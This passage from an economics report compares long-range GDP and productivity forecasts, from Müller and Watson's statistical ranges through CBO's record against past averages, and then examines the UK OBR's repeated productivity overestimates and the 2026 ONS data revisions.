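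In the last step, Müller and Watson start with equal weight on values of d from −0.4 to 1, adjust the weights according to how well each value fits the data, and combine the resulting forecasts into one distribution. They then widen the forecast range where necessary, so that it keeps its stated coverage even if persistence takes a form that d alone cannot describe. For ten-year growth in American GDP per person, using postwar data, this step leaves the range unchanged.

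Their own checks of the method are mostly reassuring. They simulated 65-year histories in which average growth occasionally shifts, as American productivity growth seems to have done, and forecast the following 32 years. The 67 percent ranges contained 58 to 69 percent of outcomes before widening and 67 to 72 percent after it. They also backtested the method on daily financial data, which offer far more separate cases than GDP, forecasting the next 130 trading days from the previous 260. The 67 percent ranges contained 71 percent of outcomes for average share returns. For short-term interest rates, which drift, they contained 53 percent before widening and 65 percent after it. These checks show that the arithmetic works for series of a similar kind, but not that future growth will resemble past growth.

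The number of waves is also a matter of judgement. For 25-year growth in American GDP per person, the 67 percent range before widening is 1.3 to 2.6 percent with twelve waves, almost the same with 24, and 0.6 to 2.3 percent with six.

### The 2014 ranges and what followed

Müller and Watson published ranges for average annual growth in American GDP per person over the ten years after 2014, from two samples.

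| Data used | 67 percent range (% a year) | 90 percent range (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–2014 | 1.1 to 3.0 | 0.3 to 3.7 |
| 1901–2014 | 0.2 to 4.5 | −1.4 to 6.2 |

Growth from 2014 to 2024 averaged 1.86 percent a year, inside all four ranges. The middle of the narrowest range is 2.05 percent, about 0.2 percentage points too high. The pandemic hardly shows in the ten-year average because GDP per person fell 2.6 percent in 2020 but rose 5.8 percent in 2021, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, leaving it 3 percent higher than in 2019.

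One success is little evidence for ranges this wide. Output per person would end the decade 20 percent higher with growth of 3.0 percent a year than with 1.1 percent. Still, ten years of 4 percent annual growth would fall outside even the 90 percent range from the postwar sample. Growth as slow as in the decades after 1999 and 2007, when it averaged 0.93 and 0.77 percent a year, would have fallen below the 67 percent range but within the 90 percent range.

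Adding the years from 1901 to 1946 increases the width of the 67 percent range from 1.9 to 4.3 points. Annual growth had a standard deviation of 7.8 points in those years and 2.4 points afterwards. Whether a forecaster should use the earlier data depends on whether wars and depressions on that scale could happen again, which the method cannot determine.

### A forecast from 1946

Müller and Watson illustrate the problem with a forecast that someone could have made in 1946 for average growth over the 46 years from 1947 to 1992. Growth had averaged 1.86 percent a year since 1901, and s, the measure of slow movements, was 8.54 points. With n and h both equal to 46, the MW0 formula gives a 67 percent range of 0.1 to 3.7 percent a year. Growth actually averaged 2.1 percent.

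The central forecast was good, but the range was far too wide in hindsight. If the forecaster had known that s would fall to 2.6 points after the war, the range would have been 1.3 to 2.4 percent. The original calculation gives a range of roughly −1.2 to 4.9 percent for the ten years after 1946, which covers growth in almost any decade of American history.

Müller and Watson defend the 1946 range as reasonable at the time, when many forecasters expected a return to the growth of the 1930s and others expected rapid growth. Müller and Watson concede that their method does not handle a fall in volatility this large, and suggest modelling volatility explicitly. But nobody in 1946 had data on the calmer economy to come. Ranges that are too narrow are more dangerous than ranges that are too wide, and a forecaster who relies on a calm period will give ranges that are too narrow if the calm ends.

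### Using 113 countries at once

If one country's history holds too few decades, other countries' histories might help. Müller, Stock and Watson (2022), in *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting*, forecast many countries jointly and obtain narrower ranges than models of one country at a time. The 2019 working-paper version, *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, sets out the model, which uses GDP per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. For country i in year t, the logarithm of GDP per person is

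y_it = f_t + c_it.

Here f is a trend that all countries share. The model ties it to the average of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The trend's growth rate can drift for decades but eventually returns to a fixed mean. The term c is the country's distance from the trend, which shrinks very slowly. The distances of countries that the model assigns to the same group move together.

Using many countries helps because it provides more cases of slow change. A century of American data contains perhaps one or two long departures from trend, while data from 113 countries contain many, which helps to show how far countries move away from trend and how quickly they return. The data provide less information than 113 independent histories would, because the countries' long-run paths have an average correlation of 0.58.

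Müller and colleagues estimate that a country's gap from the trend takes between 78 and 502 years to halve, in the middle 90 percent of cases. Convergence this slow has little effect on a ten-year forecast. For a country with half the income of the shared trend, and a gap that closes at a steady rate, catching up would add about 0.6 percentage points a year to growth if the gap halves in 78 years, and 0.1 points if it takes 502.

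The model is designed for horizons of 50 and 100 years. It filters out movements shorter than about 15 years before estimating anything, so its narrower ranges do not show how much precision a ten-year forecast would gain. It also has more than 800 parameters, and the data provide little information about some important ones, such as how far the growth rate of the shared trend can drift. The modellers have to supply a plausible range for that drift, and their choice affects how wide the forecast ranges are. Even with 118 years of data, the model estimates the trend's mean growth rate at 1.9 percent a year, with a 67 percent range of about one percentage point either side.

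## US official, private and survey forecasts

None of Lunsford and West's statistical models improved much on the past average as a central forecast. Professional forecasters have far more information than those models, such as how many workers will soon retire, which tax provisions are due to expire and whether the economy is in a slump. If that information helps over long periods, their errors should be smaller than those of the past average. CBO is a good test case because it has published a forecast every winter since 1976 and regularly compares its accuracy with that of other forecasters.

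### How CBO builds a ten-year forecast

Betz (2025), in *CBO’s Economic Forecast*, lists three main inputs to CBO's forecast of potential output: the potential labour force, the flow of services from the capital stock, and total factor productivity in the nonfarm business sector, which is most of the private economy.

The labour force is the easiest of the three to forecast. CBO expects the share of people aged 16 or over who are working or looking for work to fall from 62.5 percent in 2025 to 61.9 percent in 2036 as the population ages. Immigration is harder to predict because it can change quickly with policy.

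Productivity is much harder to forecast. Arnold (2018) points out in *How CBO Produces Its 10-Year Economic Forecast* that total factor productivity is by definition the growth that labour and capital do not explain, so a forecaster has little except its past trend to go on. According to Betz, CBO starts from a weighted average of productivity growth over the past 25 years, then adjusts it for policies or economic changes that differ significantly from those of that period.

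CBO estimates that an extra dollar's worth of public infrastructure raises potential GDP by 12.4 cents on average. It counts this as higher productivity because the national accounts attribute almost no return to public roads. CBO also calculates that a recent surge in immigration holds productivity down for about five years, because the new workers are on average younger and less educated than the rest of the workforce, but that the scientists and engineers among them add to innovation over ten years.

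Individual adjustments tend to be small, however. CBO estimates that $500 billion of extra federal infrastructure spending, paid for by cutting other spending, would raise GDP by 0.12 percent in 2034, or roughly 0.01 percentage points of growth a year. The 25-year average matters far more to the forecast, and it adapts slowly. If productivity growth dropped permanently from 1.5 to 0.5 percent a year, an equally weighted 25-year average would still be 1.3 percent five years later. Giving recent years more weight would make the average adapt faster, but the forecast would also react more to temporary slumps.

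For roughly the first half of its ten-year forecast, CBO estimates the business cycle as well as the trend. After that, it assumes that actual output grows at the same rate as potential output but stays about half a percent below it, which was the average gap from 1961 to 2009. In an older version of the method, CBO forecast actual GDP for only two years and then moved it gradually to potential over the next eight.

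The starting gap therefore affects the ten-year forecast. If potential output grows 2 percent a year and the economy starts 4 percent below potential, it must grow about 2.4 percent a year to end the decade half a percent below. An economy that starts 2 percent above potential grows only about 1.7 percent a year to reach the same point. This is the return-to-trend forecast from the debate over unit roots, except that CBO re-estimates the trend every year.

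### The Blue Chip consensus and the survey panel

Each private forecaster in the Blue Chip consensus uses its own method and makes its own assumptions about future taxes and spending. The newsletter does not report those assumptions. The consensus comes out monthly, but only the March and October issues look more than two years ahead, and CBO notes that even those currently cover just seven years.

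The Philadelphia Fed's Survey of Professional Forecasters is more useful here because its ten-year question covers average annual growth over the current year and the next nine. Panelists give one number and need not say how much of it comes from labour, capital or productivity. As a result, errors in the survey median can't be traced to particular inputs, as CBO's staff can do with errors in their own forecast.

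### The record over two and five years

In its 2023 review, CBO compares its forecasts of real output growth with those of the Administration (the President's economic team) and the Blue Chip consensus. The five-year comparison covers forecasts made from 1979 to 2018. The last two rows of the table are naive benchmarks for the same 40 dates, calculated from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' annual GDP figures. In these, forecast growth equals average growth over the previous 10 or 30 years.

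| Five-year forecasts of real growth, made 1979–2018 | RMSE (points) | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CBO | 1.1 | +0.2 |
| Administration | 1.2 | +0.5 |
| Blue Chip consensus | 1.0 | +0.1 |
| Previous 10-year average | 1.1 | +0.1 |
| Previous 30-year average | 1.1 | +0.5 |

The professional forecasts were not meaningfully more accurate than the past averages. Blue Chip has the lowest RMSE, but its five-year forecasts usually date from March and CBO's from around January, so Blue Chip's forecasters had more recent economic news. The forty five-year periods also include only eight that do not overlap, far too few to distinguish an RMSE of 1.0 from one of 1.1.

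The comparison is a little unfair to the professionals, because the benchmarks use today's revised data for both past growth and outcomes. BEA's 1999 revisions, which included a new treatment of software, raised its estimate of average growth from 1992 to 1998 by 0.4 percentage points a year. Forecasts made in the early 1990s used the old definitions and score worse as a result. But the professionals also had information about recessions, taxes and demographics that the benchmarks don't use, and it gave them no visible advantage.

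The Administration's forecasts were the most optimistic, partly because they assume that Congress will adopt the President's budget, while CBO's assume current law. CBO's January 2009 forecast left out the large stimulus act that Congress passed in February, although many Blue Chip forecasters already expected a stimulus. The Administration's forecasts are not always independent of CBO's, since the incoming Clinton Administration adopted CBO's projections in 1993. When CBO tested the differences in RMSE across its economic variables and horizons, its forecasts were more accurate than the Administration's by a statistically significant amount in only 4 of 20 cases, and the Administration's were never more accurate than CBO's by a statistically significant amount.

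Two-year forecasts were slightly less accurate than five-year ones. For two-year forecasts made from 1980 to 2021, the RMSE was 1.3 percentage points for CBO and Blue Chip and 1.5 for the Administration. If each year's error were independent, CBO's RMSE would fall from 1.3 points at two years to about 0.8 at five, but it fell only to 1.1. Some errors must therefore persist for years, as they do when a slump drags on or forecasters misjudge the trend.

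CBO updated the record in July 2025 and added the Survey of Professional Forecasters, but the comparison still covers forecasts only up to five years ahead. The 2023 review says that longer comparisons are impossible because some of the data do not exist. CBO forecast only six years ahead until 1992, and Blue Chip has no ten-year figure. Researchers could still score the ten-year forecasts that CBO has made since then.

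### Scoring the ten-year forecasts

The table compares four CBO growth forecasts with outcomes for decades that have ended. These are only a sample of CBO's forecasts, and the table omits the survey's ten-year medians. Outcomes and past averages come from BEA's annual figures. All numbers are percent a year, with errors in brackets calculated from unrounded figures.

| Decade | Actual growth | CBO | Previous 10 years | Previous 30 years |
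|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–2001 | 3.5 | 2.08 (−1.5) | 3.0 (−0.5) | 3.5 (−0.1) |
| 2001–2010 | 1.8 | 3.15 (+1.4) | 3.4 (+1.7) | 3.3 (+1.5) |
| 2014–2023 | 2.4 | 2.6 (+0.2) | 1.8 (−0.6) | 2.9 (+0.4) |
| 2016–2025 | 2.4 | 2.0 (−0.4) | 1.6 (−0.8) | 2.7 (+0.3) |
| RMSE | | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The CBO figures are different kinds of forecast. The first two come from Money and Banking's blog post *Forecasting Trend Growth*, which measures CBO's view of the trend by the growth of potential output in the last three years of a CBO projection. The 1992 projection ran for only five years, so *Forecasting Trend Growth* adds its own extension. The third figure is the ten-year average in CBO's *Economic Growth Is Projected to Be Solid in the Near Term*, from February 2014. The last is a forecast of 2.0 percent for "the coming decade" that CBO published once it had data for 2015, and the table treats it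 as a forecast for 2016 to 2025.

CBO's error was smaller than the 10-year average's in three of the four decades, and smaller than the 30-year average's in two. The RMSE ranking depends almost entirely on the 1992 figure, which is the least reliable of the four. Without it, the RMSEs are 0.8 for CBO, 1.1 for the 10-year average and 0.9 for the 30-year average. The experts may have a small advantage at a ten-year horizon, but four cases, two of them overlapping, are not enough to establish this.

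The past averages can be tested as forecasts for all 25 decades since the survey's ten-year question began, from 1992–2001 to 2016–2025. The 10-year average had an RMSE of 1.0 points and an average error of +0.4 points, while the 30-year average had an RMSE of 0.9 and an average error of +0.7. A ten-year forecaster needs an RMSE clearly below 0.9 to claim to have beaten both averages over this period, which is not a demanding standard when actual growth ranged from 1.5 to 3.5 percent.

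The 30-year average was too high for every decade that began in 1999 or later. Its main weakness is that it does not account for the labour force. GDP grew 3.2 percent a year from 1950 to 2015, and extending that rate would have given a forecast 0.8 points too high for 2016–2025. CBO's forecast was much lower, largely because it expected the labour force to grow more slowly, since the baby boom and the entry of women into paid work could not be repeated. That reasoning was right, and although CBO adjusted too far and its forecast was too low, its error was half as large.

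Growth after the financial crisis was also slower than the survey panel expected. In the Philadelphia Fed's *Forecasters See Stronger Labor Market* (2012), 45 forecasters expected growth of 2.3 percent in 2012, 2.7 in 2013, 3.0 in 2014 and 3.1 in 2015. Actual growth was 2.3, 2.1, 2.5 and 2.9 percent. The panel's forecasts were too high by an average of 0.3 points a year, and the 30-year average growth rate would have been too high by the same amount. In the Philadelphia Fed's *Unchanged Outlook for Growth, but Brighter Outlook for Labor Markets* (2015), the panel's forecasts for 2015 to 2018 averaged 2.9 percent. Growth averaged 2.5 percent, closer to the 30-year average of 2.7 percent.

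### Three changes in productivity growth

The largest errors in forecasts of trend growth came with lasting changes in productivity growth. CBO identifies three such changes in output per hour in the nonfarm business sector since the 1970s.

Output per hour grew 2.8 percent a year for 25 years before a slowdown began in 1974, then only about 1.5 percent a year until the mid-1990s. Most forecasters in the 1970s expected the old rate to return, so their growth forecasts for the second half of the decade were too high. The nonfarm business sector produces roughly three-quarters of GDP, so if hours worked do not change, a 1.3-point fall in its productivity growth lowers GDP growth by about one point a year and leaves GDP about a tenth lower after ten years than it would otherwise have been.

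In 1997 productivity growth rose to more than 3 percent a year, as information technology improved and firms invested heavily in it. It stayed high for nearly a decade. Forecasters underestimated productivity growth for the first several years, and their GDP forecasts were too low.

Productivity growth then slowed again in 2006, averaging 1.4 percent a year up to 2022. CBO says that economists do not fully understand why. The deep recession and slow recovery explain part of it, slower labour force growth reduced investment, and some researchers suspect that new technologies were spreading more slowly from firm to firm. Forecasters in 2007 could not have known the cause and did not know the size of the slowdown. CBO notes that such shifts are easy to identify only several years after they happen.

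The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticizes CBO for repeatedly underestimating growth, which was 4.4 percent a year from 1983 to 1989 and again from 1996 to 2000, and calls the extrapolation of historical trends lazy. CBO did underestimate growth in those years, but at the start of 1983 the economy was just coming out of a deep recession, and the previous 10-year and 30-year averages were also too low for the next five years, by 2.2 and 1.3 percentage points. After 2000, CBO mostly overestimated growth, so a forecaster who had concluded from the 1990s that it was always too pessimistic would have done badly in the following decade.

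CBO's two-year errors are larger for forecasts made near the peak of a business cycle, because forecasters rarely see a recession coming and often do not recognise one until well after it has started. Until the early 1990s the economy usually grew fast for several quarters after a recession. Recoveries have since been slower, and forecasters who expected the earlier pattern to continue were too optimistic.

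### How CBO lowered its estimate of potential output

A forecast that assumes a return to potential output can be only as accurate as its estimate of potential output. The blog Money and Banking compared the estimates that CBO published from the early 1990s to 2015. CBO repeatedly raised them in the 1990s and repeatedly lowered them after 2000, which the blog attributes to forecasters learning slowly about a change in trend.

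The revisions change estimates of past output gaps as well as forecasts. In 1998, the best estimates put output more than 3 percent above potential, which would suggest slower growth to come and a risk of inflation. By 2015, the estimated gap for 1998 was close to zero, because statisticians had raised their estimate of actual GDP by nearly 3 percent and CBO had raised its estimate of potential GDP by almost 6 percent. At the end of 2005, output seemed to be at least 1.5 percent below potential. Later estimates put it roughly at potential, almost entirely because CBO had lowered its estimate of potential GDP.

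The largest cuts followed the financial crisis. Between January 2007 and February 2014, CBO lowered its projection of potential output for 2017 by 7.3 percent, according to the summary in beSpacific's *Revisions to CBO's Projection of Potential Output Since 2007*. Brookings, a Washington research institute, later put the total cut since 2007 at about 9 percent. If CBO had the 2007 level right, a 9 percent cut means its forecast of potential growth was too high by about 0.9 percentage points a year for a decade.

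Brookings reports that about half of the 9 percent came from a reassessment of trends that began before the recession. *CBO Keeps Revising Down Potential GDP*, from the left-leaning Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR), examines the inputs to CBO's estimates for the nonfarm business sector. Compared with CBO's estimates ten years earlier, lower potential hours worked took 0.43 percentage points a year off the growth of potential output, and lower investment took off another 0.37. The decline in hours started well before the crisis. The labour force, supposedly the easiest input to forecast, therefore accounted for a large part of the error.

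CBO's cuts to its estimates of potential output also reduced the recovery it expected. In February 2014 it forecast growth of 2.6 percent a year for 2014 to 2023, about 0.3 points less than a year before. It had lowered its estimate of potential output in 2023 by 1.5 percent, and it now thought actual GDP was closer to potential than previously estimated, which left less room for catch-up growth. The new forecast was too high by 0.2 points, but the earlier figure of about 2.9 percent would have been too high by 0.5.

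This helps to explain why forecasts of a full recovery after 2007 failed. In the official estimates, the gap between actual and potential output closed largely because CBO kept lowering potential output. In a table of output gaps made years later, the economy therefore appears to have returned to potential.

### Forecasts for 2026 to 2036

The current US forecasts are mostly close to 2 percent, except for the Administration's.

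| Forecaster | Period | Real growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| CBO, February 2026 | 2027–2036 | 1.8 |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters median, first quarter of 2026 | 2026–2035 | 2.1 |
| Livingston Survey, June 2026 | Next ten years | 2.0 |
| Administration, 2026 | 11-year budget period | 3.0 |

The long-range growth forecast in the Livingston Survey, another Philadelphia Fed survey of economists, had not changed since December 2025. Long-range forecasts move slowly even when the short-term outlook changes a lot. In the Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), the panel raised its forecast for 2026 growth by 0.7 percentage points in three months, to 2.5 percent.

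CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) forecasts growth of 2.2 percent in 2026, helped by the tax and spending law of 2025, and 1.8 percent in every later period. CBO expects potential output to grow 2.1 percent a year from 2026 to 2030 and 1.8 percent a year from 2031 to 2036. Actual output therefore falls about 1 percent relative to potential by 2030, then grows at the same rate, as in the method described above.

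Slow growth in the number of workers lowers the forecast. Bove (2026), in *Trump’s immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce*, reports that CBO now expects the population to grow 0.3 percent a year over the next decade. That is half the rate it expected a year earlier, and would leave 2.4 million fewer people of working age by 2035.

CBO (2026) expects generative artificial intelligence (AI) to raise productivity growth as businesses adopt it. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, puts CBO's allowance for this at 0.1 percentage points a year from 2026 to 2036. Over ten years that adds up to 1 percent, which matches Bove's report that CBO expects output in 2036 to be 1 percent higher than it would have been without AI. CBO names AI as one of the main uncertainties in its forecast, which reflects economic developments only up to December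 3, 2025.

The Administration's forecast of 3.0 percent a year, in the White House's *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026), implies an economy about 12 percent larger after ten years than CBO's forecast of 1.8 percent does. If AI were the only difference between the two forecasts, it would have to add 1.3 points a year to growth instead of the 0.1 points CBO assumes. The nearest precedent is the acceleration in productivity after 1997. Growth in output per hour rose from about 1.5 to more than 3 percent a year, adding a little over one point to annual GDP growth, and the faster growth lasted almost ten years. So a change of nearly the required size has happened once in CBO's history, when the labour force was growing much faster than CBO now expects.

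Of the 25 overlapping decades from 1992–2001 to 2016–2025, only the seven that began between 1992 and 1998 averaged growth of 3 percent or more. No later decade averaged more than 2.7 percent. The Administration's figure is still within the range of CBO's past errors. CBO's five-year forecasts made since 1976 had an RMSE of 1.2 percentage points, so one RMSE either side of 1.8 percent is a range of 0.6 to 3.0 percent.

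## UK productivity forecasts since 2010

CBO's largest errors came when American productivity growth changed and forecasters took years to recognise it. Britain had a longer run of forecast errors, almost all of them overestimates. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which the government set up in 2010 to make independent forecasts of the economy and the public finances, expected growth in output per hour to recover from the 2008 financial crisis, but year after year it did not.

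The OBR forecasts only about five years ahead, but its successive forecasts show how long the same error can last. Productivity growth half a percentage point below forecast could leave government borrowing £40 billion higher, according to the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published in October.

### Why a return to the old rate seemed prudent

Output per hour grew by a little over 2 percent a year before the crisis. For its first seven years, the OBR assumed that growth would return to about 2 percent in the medium term, according to Prospect's *The government’s economic plan has been torpedoed by a productivity shift* (October 2017).

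In 2010 the OBR's forecast looked cautious. The old average was based on decades of growth, while the record since 2007 covered little more than a recession. The OBR also expected only the growth rate to recover and did not expect output per hour to catch up with its old trend line, so it was already treating much of the shortfall as permanent.

Economists could also point to temporary causes. Simon Wren-Lewis, a member of the OBR's advisory panel, notes on his blog Mainly Macro (2017) that new employees are often less productive at first than experienced colleagues, so a burst of hiring can lower output per hour for a while.

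In the mid-2010s the OBR called the return of sustained productivity growth the key judgement in its forecast, as City AM's *Productivity puzzle troubles UK forecasters* reported. The OBR warned that if productivity stayed weak, the economy might grow only about 1 percent a year.

Productivity stayed weak. It rose 1.5 percent in 2016, which looked like the start of a recovery, but the improvement did not last. By October 2017 the OBR put average growth over the previous five years at 0.2 percent a year, against 2.1 percent before the crisis, according to Public Finance's *OBR budget revises down productivity growth forecast for UK* (2017). A 2012 forecast of 2.1 percent growth every year would have overestimated output per hour in 2017 by about 10 percent. A forecast that climbed evenly from 1 to 2 percent, which is closer to what the OBR did, would have overestimated it by about 7 percent.

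### The downgrade of November 2017

The OBR changed its mind in its *Forecast evaluation report* of October 2017. It argued that the longer productivity remained weak, the less plausible it became that the causes would largely fade within five years. It still expected some recovery from the very poor recent figures, but much less than it had previously forecast.

In March 2017 the OBR forecast that trend productivity growth, meaning growth with the effects of the business cycle removed, would reach 1.8 percent in 2021. In November it forecast 1.2 percent at the end of the five years, and its *Box sets » Labour market » Productivity* confirms this figure. City AM's *Budget 2017* (2017) reports that forecast productivity growth was on average 0.7 points a year lower than before. A cut of that size leaves output per hour about 3.5 percent lower after five years than previously forecast. The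 OBR also cut its forecast of GDP growth in 2020 from 1.9 to 1.3 percent.

By 2025 the OBR was giving more weight to the years since the crisis and assumed productivity growth of 1.25 percent. Resolution Foundation's *Trend setters* (2025) places this about halfway between the pre-crisis average of 2.2 percent and the 0.5 percent of the decade after the crisis. The assumption equals a weighted average of those two rates, with a weight of 44 percent on the pre-crisis rate.

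### The downgrade of November 2025

In March 2025 the OBR kept its assumption for trend productivity growth at 1.25 percent, having lowered it from about 2.2 percent over ten years. It conceded in *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity* (2025) that successive forecasts had been too optimistic. It did not cut the assumption again because recent data were volatile and some of the weakness might be temporary, according to City AM's *Productivity growth twitchy in wake-up call for OBR and Reeves*. The OBR also published a scenario in which productivity growth stayed at 0.3 percent, its rate since the pandemic. The government would then still be borrowing 1.4 percent of GDP for day-to-day spending in 2030.

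The OBR cut its forecast for trend productivity growth in November 2025, after a wider review of the economy's capacity to grow. It forecast growth of 0.7 percent in 2026, 0.8 percent in both 2027 and 2028, 0.9 percent in 2029 and 1.0 percent in 2030, Moore reported in *MNI BRIEF*. At these rates productivity would rise 4.3 percent over five years, compared with 6.4 percent at a steady 1.25 percent a year.

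The OBR's *Briefing paper No.9* (2025) sets out the reasoning and reviews Britain's record alongside those of other countries. Its central judgement is that total factor productivity growth reaches 0.8 percent in 2030. A final rate of 1.0 percent is equivalent to a weighted average of 0.5 percent and the pre-crisis average of 2.2 percent, with a weight of only 29 percent on the pre-crisis average.

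### New data made the misses smaller

In September 2026, ten months later, the Office for National Statistics (ONS), the UK's statistics agency, revised its estimates of past productivity growth. It had taken average working hours directly from the Labour Force Survey, a household survey. The new estimates combine several sources and allow explicitly for holidays, sickness and overtime, as ONS's *Component approach to measuring labour productivity, UK* describes. They show that Britons worked fewer hours than the survey implied, and so produced more in each hour. *Introducing our improved measure of productivity* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the revision raised estimated average growth in output per hour between 2009 and 2019 from 0.7 to 1.3 percent a year. The new figures became the headline measure in November.

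The OBR puts average growth in output per hour from 2010 to 2024 at 0.4 percent a year on the old data and 1.0 percent on the new. To show how much the OBR's assumptions matter, each row of the table compares output per hour after five years of growth at the rate the OBR expected to reach with its level after five years of average growth. The figures are approximate because the OBR's forecasts rose gradually to the expected rates and actual growth varied between periods.

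| Forecast | Rate expected by the later years (% a year) | Error in level after five years, old data | Error in level after five years, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | about 2.0 | +8% | +5% |
| 2015 | about 2.2 | +9% | +6% |
| March 2017 | 1.8 | +7% | +4% |
| November 2017 | 1.2 | +4% | +1% |

The new data leave the forecasts made before 2017 clearly too high, but they remove most of the error in the November 2017 assumption.

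The revision matters even more for the last forecast before the pandemic, from March 2020. According to the Resolution Foundation, output per hour on the old measure was about 5 percent below the level that forecast implied in the second quarter of 2026. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles (2026) report in *Q3 2026* that output per hour on the new measure was 8.8 percent above its 2019 level in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to steady growth of 1.2 percent a year. But their figures also imply that output per hour was only 2 percent above its 2019 level in the third quarter of 2024. Steady growth of 1.2 percent a year would have put it 4 percent higher than it was.

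The OBR's autumn 2024 forecast runs until 2029. Output per hour in 2024 was 1.3 percent below that forecast. On the new measure, output per hour then grew 6.7 percent in the two years to the third quarter of 2026, whereas it would have grown 2.5 percent at the OBR's assumed rate.

Earlier revisions had also made the record look better. City AM reported that new figures in 2014 cut the shortfall in output per hour relative to its pre-crisis trend from 13 to 11 percent. The OBR's *Rewriting recent history real GDP revisions* (2017) gives a larger example. The Bank of England had expected revised data to show GDP in the third quarter of 2012 1.2 percent above its level two years earlier. By 2017 the official figure was 3.1 percent.

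The 2026 revision is different because it hardly changes GDP. The OBR's GDP forecasts are therefore about as accurate on the new data as on the old. GDP is output per hour multiplied by hours worked, so the faster growth in output per hour is matched by slower growth in hours. Average hours fell by 0.3 percent a year between 2010 and 2024 on the new data, whereas they rose by 0.2 percent a year on the old. Growth in output per worker was revised from 0.6 to 0.7 percent a year. The hours figures may change again because the ONS is still investigating the assumption that workers take all the holiday they are entitled to.

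### Three rules a forecaster could have used

A forecaster after 2008 could have used the average growth rate from before the crisis, the average since, or a mixture of the two. The table shows the results of applying these rules at the end of 2009 and the end of 2019, with equal weights in the mixture.

For the first date, the average since the crisis comes from the official growth rates for 2007–2019 and 2009–2019, which together imply that output per hour fell by about 1 percent between 2007 and 2009. For the second date, it is 0.5 percent a year, the official estimate before the revision. The outcomes use the revised data. Growth rates are in percent a year and errors are in percentage points.

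| Rule | Forecast, end of 2009 | Error, 2009–2019 | Forecast, end of 2019 | Error, 2019 to Q3 2024 | Error, 2019 to Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-crisis average | 2.2 | +0.9 | 2.2 | +1.8 | +1.0 |
| Average since the crisis | −0.5 | −1.8 | 0.5 | +0.1 | −0.7 |
| Half of each | 0.9 | −0.5 | 1.4 | +1.0 | +0.2 |
| Actual growth | | 1.3 | | 0.4 | 1.2 |

The mixture was the best rule for the ten years from 2009. It would also have been the best on the old data, with an error of +0.2 points. From 2019 the post-crisis average was almost exactly right for five years, and anyone judging the rules at the end of 2024 would have chosen it. After two more years, both strong, the mixture was again more accurate.

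The pre-crisis average was the worst rule over both periods from 2019, and forecasters could have known fairly early that it was too high. On the old data, annual productivity growth after 2009 ran 1.5 points below the pre-crisis rate. If annual growth has a standard deviation of 1.5 points around its average, a gap of that size reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for statistical significance, after four years. The gap would then have reached the threshold at the end of 2013, four years before the OBR acted. With a standard deviation of 2.5 points, it would take eleven years.

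Choosing between the other two rules is much harder. The OBR's 1.25 percent and the post-crisis 0.5 percent differ by only 0.75 points, so separating them at the same threshold takes 16 years of data, even with the smaller standard deviation. The OBR could have dropped the old average by about 2014, but it would not have had enough data to choose between the two lower rates.

In hindsight, the slowdown may also have begun before the financial crisis. Soft Machines' *Why productivity growth is important* (2025) fits two growth rates to the old ONS data and finds 2.1 percent before a break in about 2005 and 0.48 percent after it. If the slowdown did begin before the crisis, the crisis cannot fully explain it, and waiting for the effects of the crisis to fade was less reasonable than it seemed.

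### Too slow, or too quick?

Critics in 2017 thought the OBR should have seen the problem sooner. A commentary from that October, preserved on the change-tracking site News Sniffer, argued that theory and evidence had both pointed to a long, slow recovery from a financial crisis. The Resolution Foundation later objected to the eight-year gap between the 2017 downgrade and the next review.

In 2025, by contrast, economists at the forecasting firm Pantheon Macroeconomics called it unreasonably pessimistic to assume that productivity would stay almost stagnant forever, and noted that tax records showed faster growth than the Labour Force Survey did, according to City AM's *OBR risks being ‘unreasonably pessimistic’ as Reeves set to be given leeway*. IPPR, a left-leaning think tank, argued in *Navigating in the fog* that the latest data were too prone to revision to justify a downgrade. Labour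 politicians objected to the timing, and one MP suggested that the OBR had political reasons for it, according to City AM's *OBR hands Rachel Reeves first damning pre-Budget report on UK economy*.

The OBR defends its forecasts by arguing that short runs of data are a poor guide to the trend, and that British labour statistics have been especially unreliable. This is a good defence of its forecasts up to about 2013, but a weaker one for the next four years. It also supports the decision to wait in March 2025 better than the decision to cut the forecast that November. Newer figures have since replaced the survey data that made the 2025 downgrade look overdue. They show growth of 1.0 percent a year from 2010 to 2024, equal to the new forecast for 2030. The Resolution Foundation's *Revision of labour* (2026) says that the OBR's assumption now looks lower than the post-crisis average.

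Output per hour grew 2.5 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, far above the OBR's trend forecast of 0.7 percent for that year. The OBR looked for signs that artificial intelligence (AI) caused the pickup. Growth in output per worker had accelerated in information technology and professional services, but also in hotels, restaurants and shops, where AI probably matters less so far.

The OBR finished its October 2026 forecast before it could use the new hours data. It expects trend productivity growth of 0.7 percent in 2027, rising to 1.1 percent in 2031, and will decide in its next forecast whether to change those rates. The new data also show average hours falling, so the OBR could raise its forecast for output per hour without raising its GDP forecast, if it lowered its forecast for average hours by the same amount.

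## Long-range IMF, World Bank and consensus forecasts for many countries

Britain's productivity forecasts were too high for years, but one country isn't enough to show whether forecasters tend to be too optimistic or were just unlucky. Forecasts that the same organisations make for dozens of countries are a better test. The main ones come from Consensus Economics, a firm that surveys professional forecasters several times a year; the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble; and the World Bank, which lends to poorer countries for development.

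### Consensus forecasts from ten years earlier

*The Growth Forecast Puzzle* (Kose, Ohnsorge and Sugawara, 2019) studied long-range consensus forecasts for 38 countries that produce about 90 percent of world GDP. Forecasts made a decade earlier exceeded actual global growth in every year from 2008 to 2018 except 2010. In 2010 they were still too high for about half of the advanced economies and a quarter of the others. On average the long-range forecasts were 1.2 percentage points too high, compared with 0.7 points for forecasts three years ahead.

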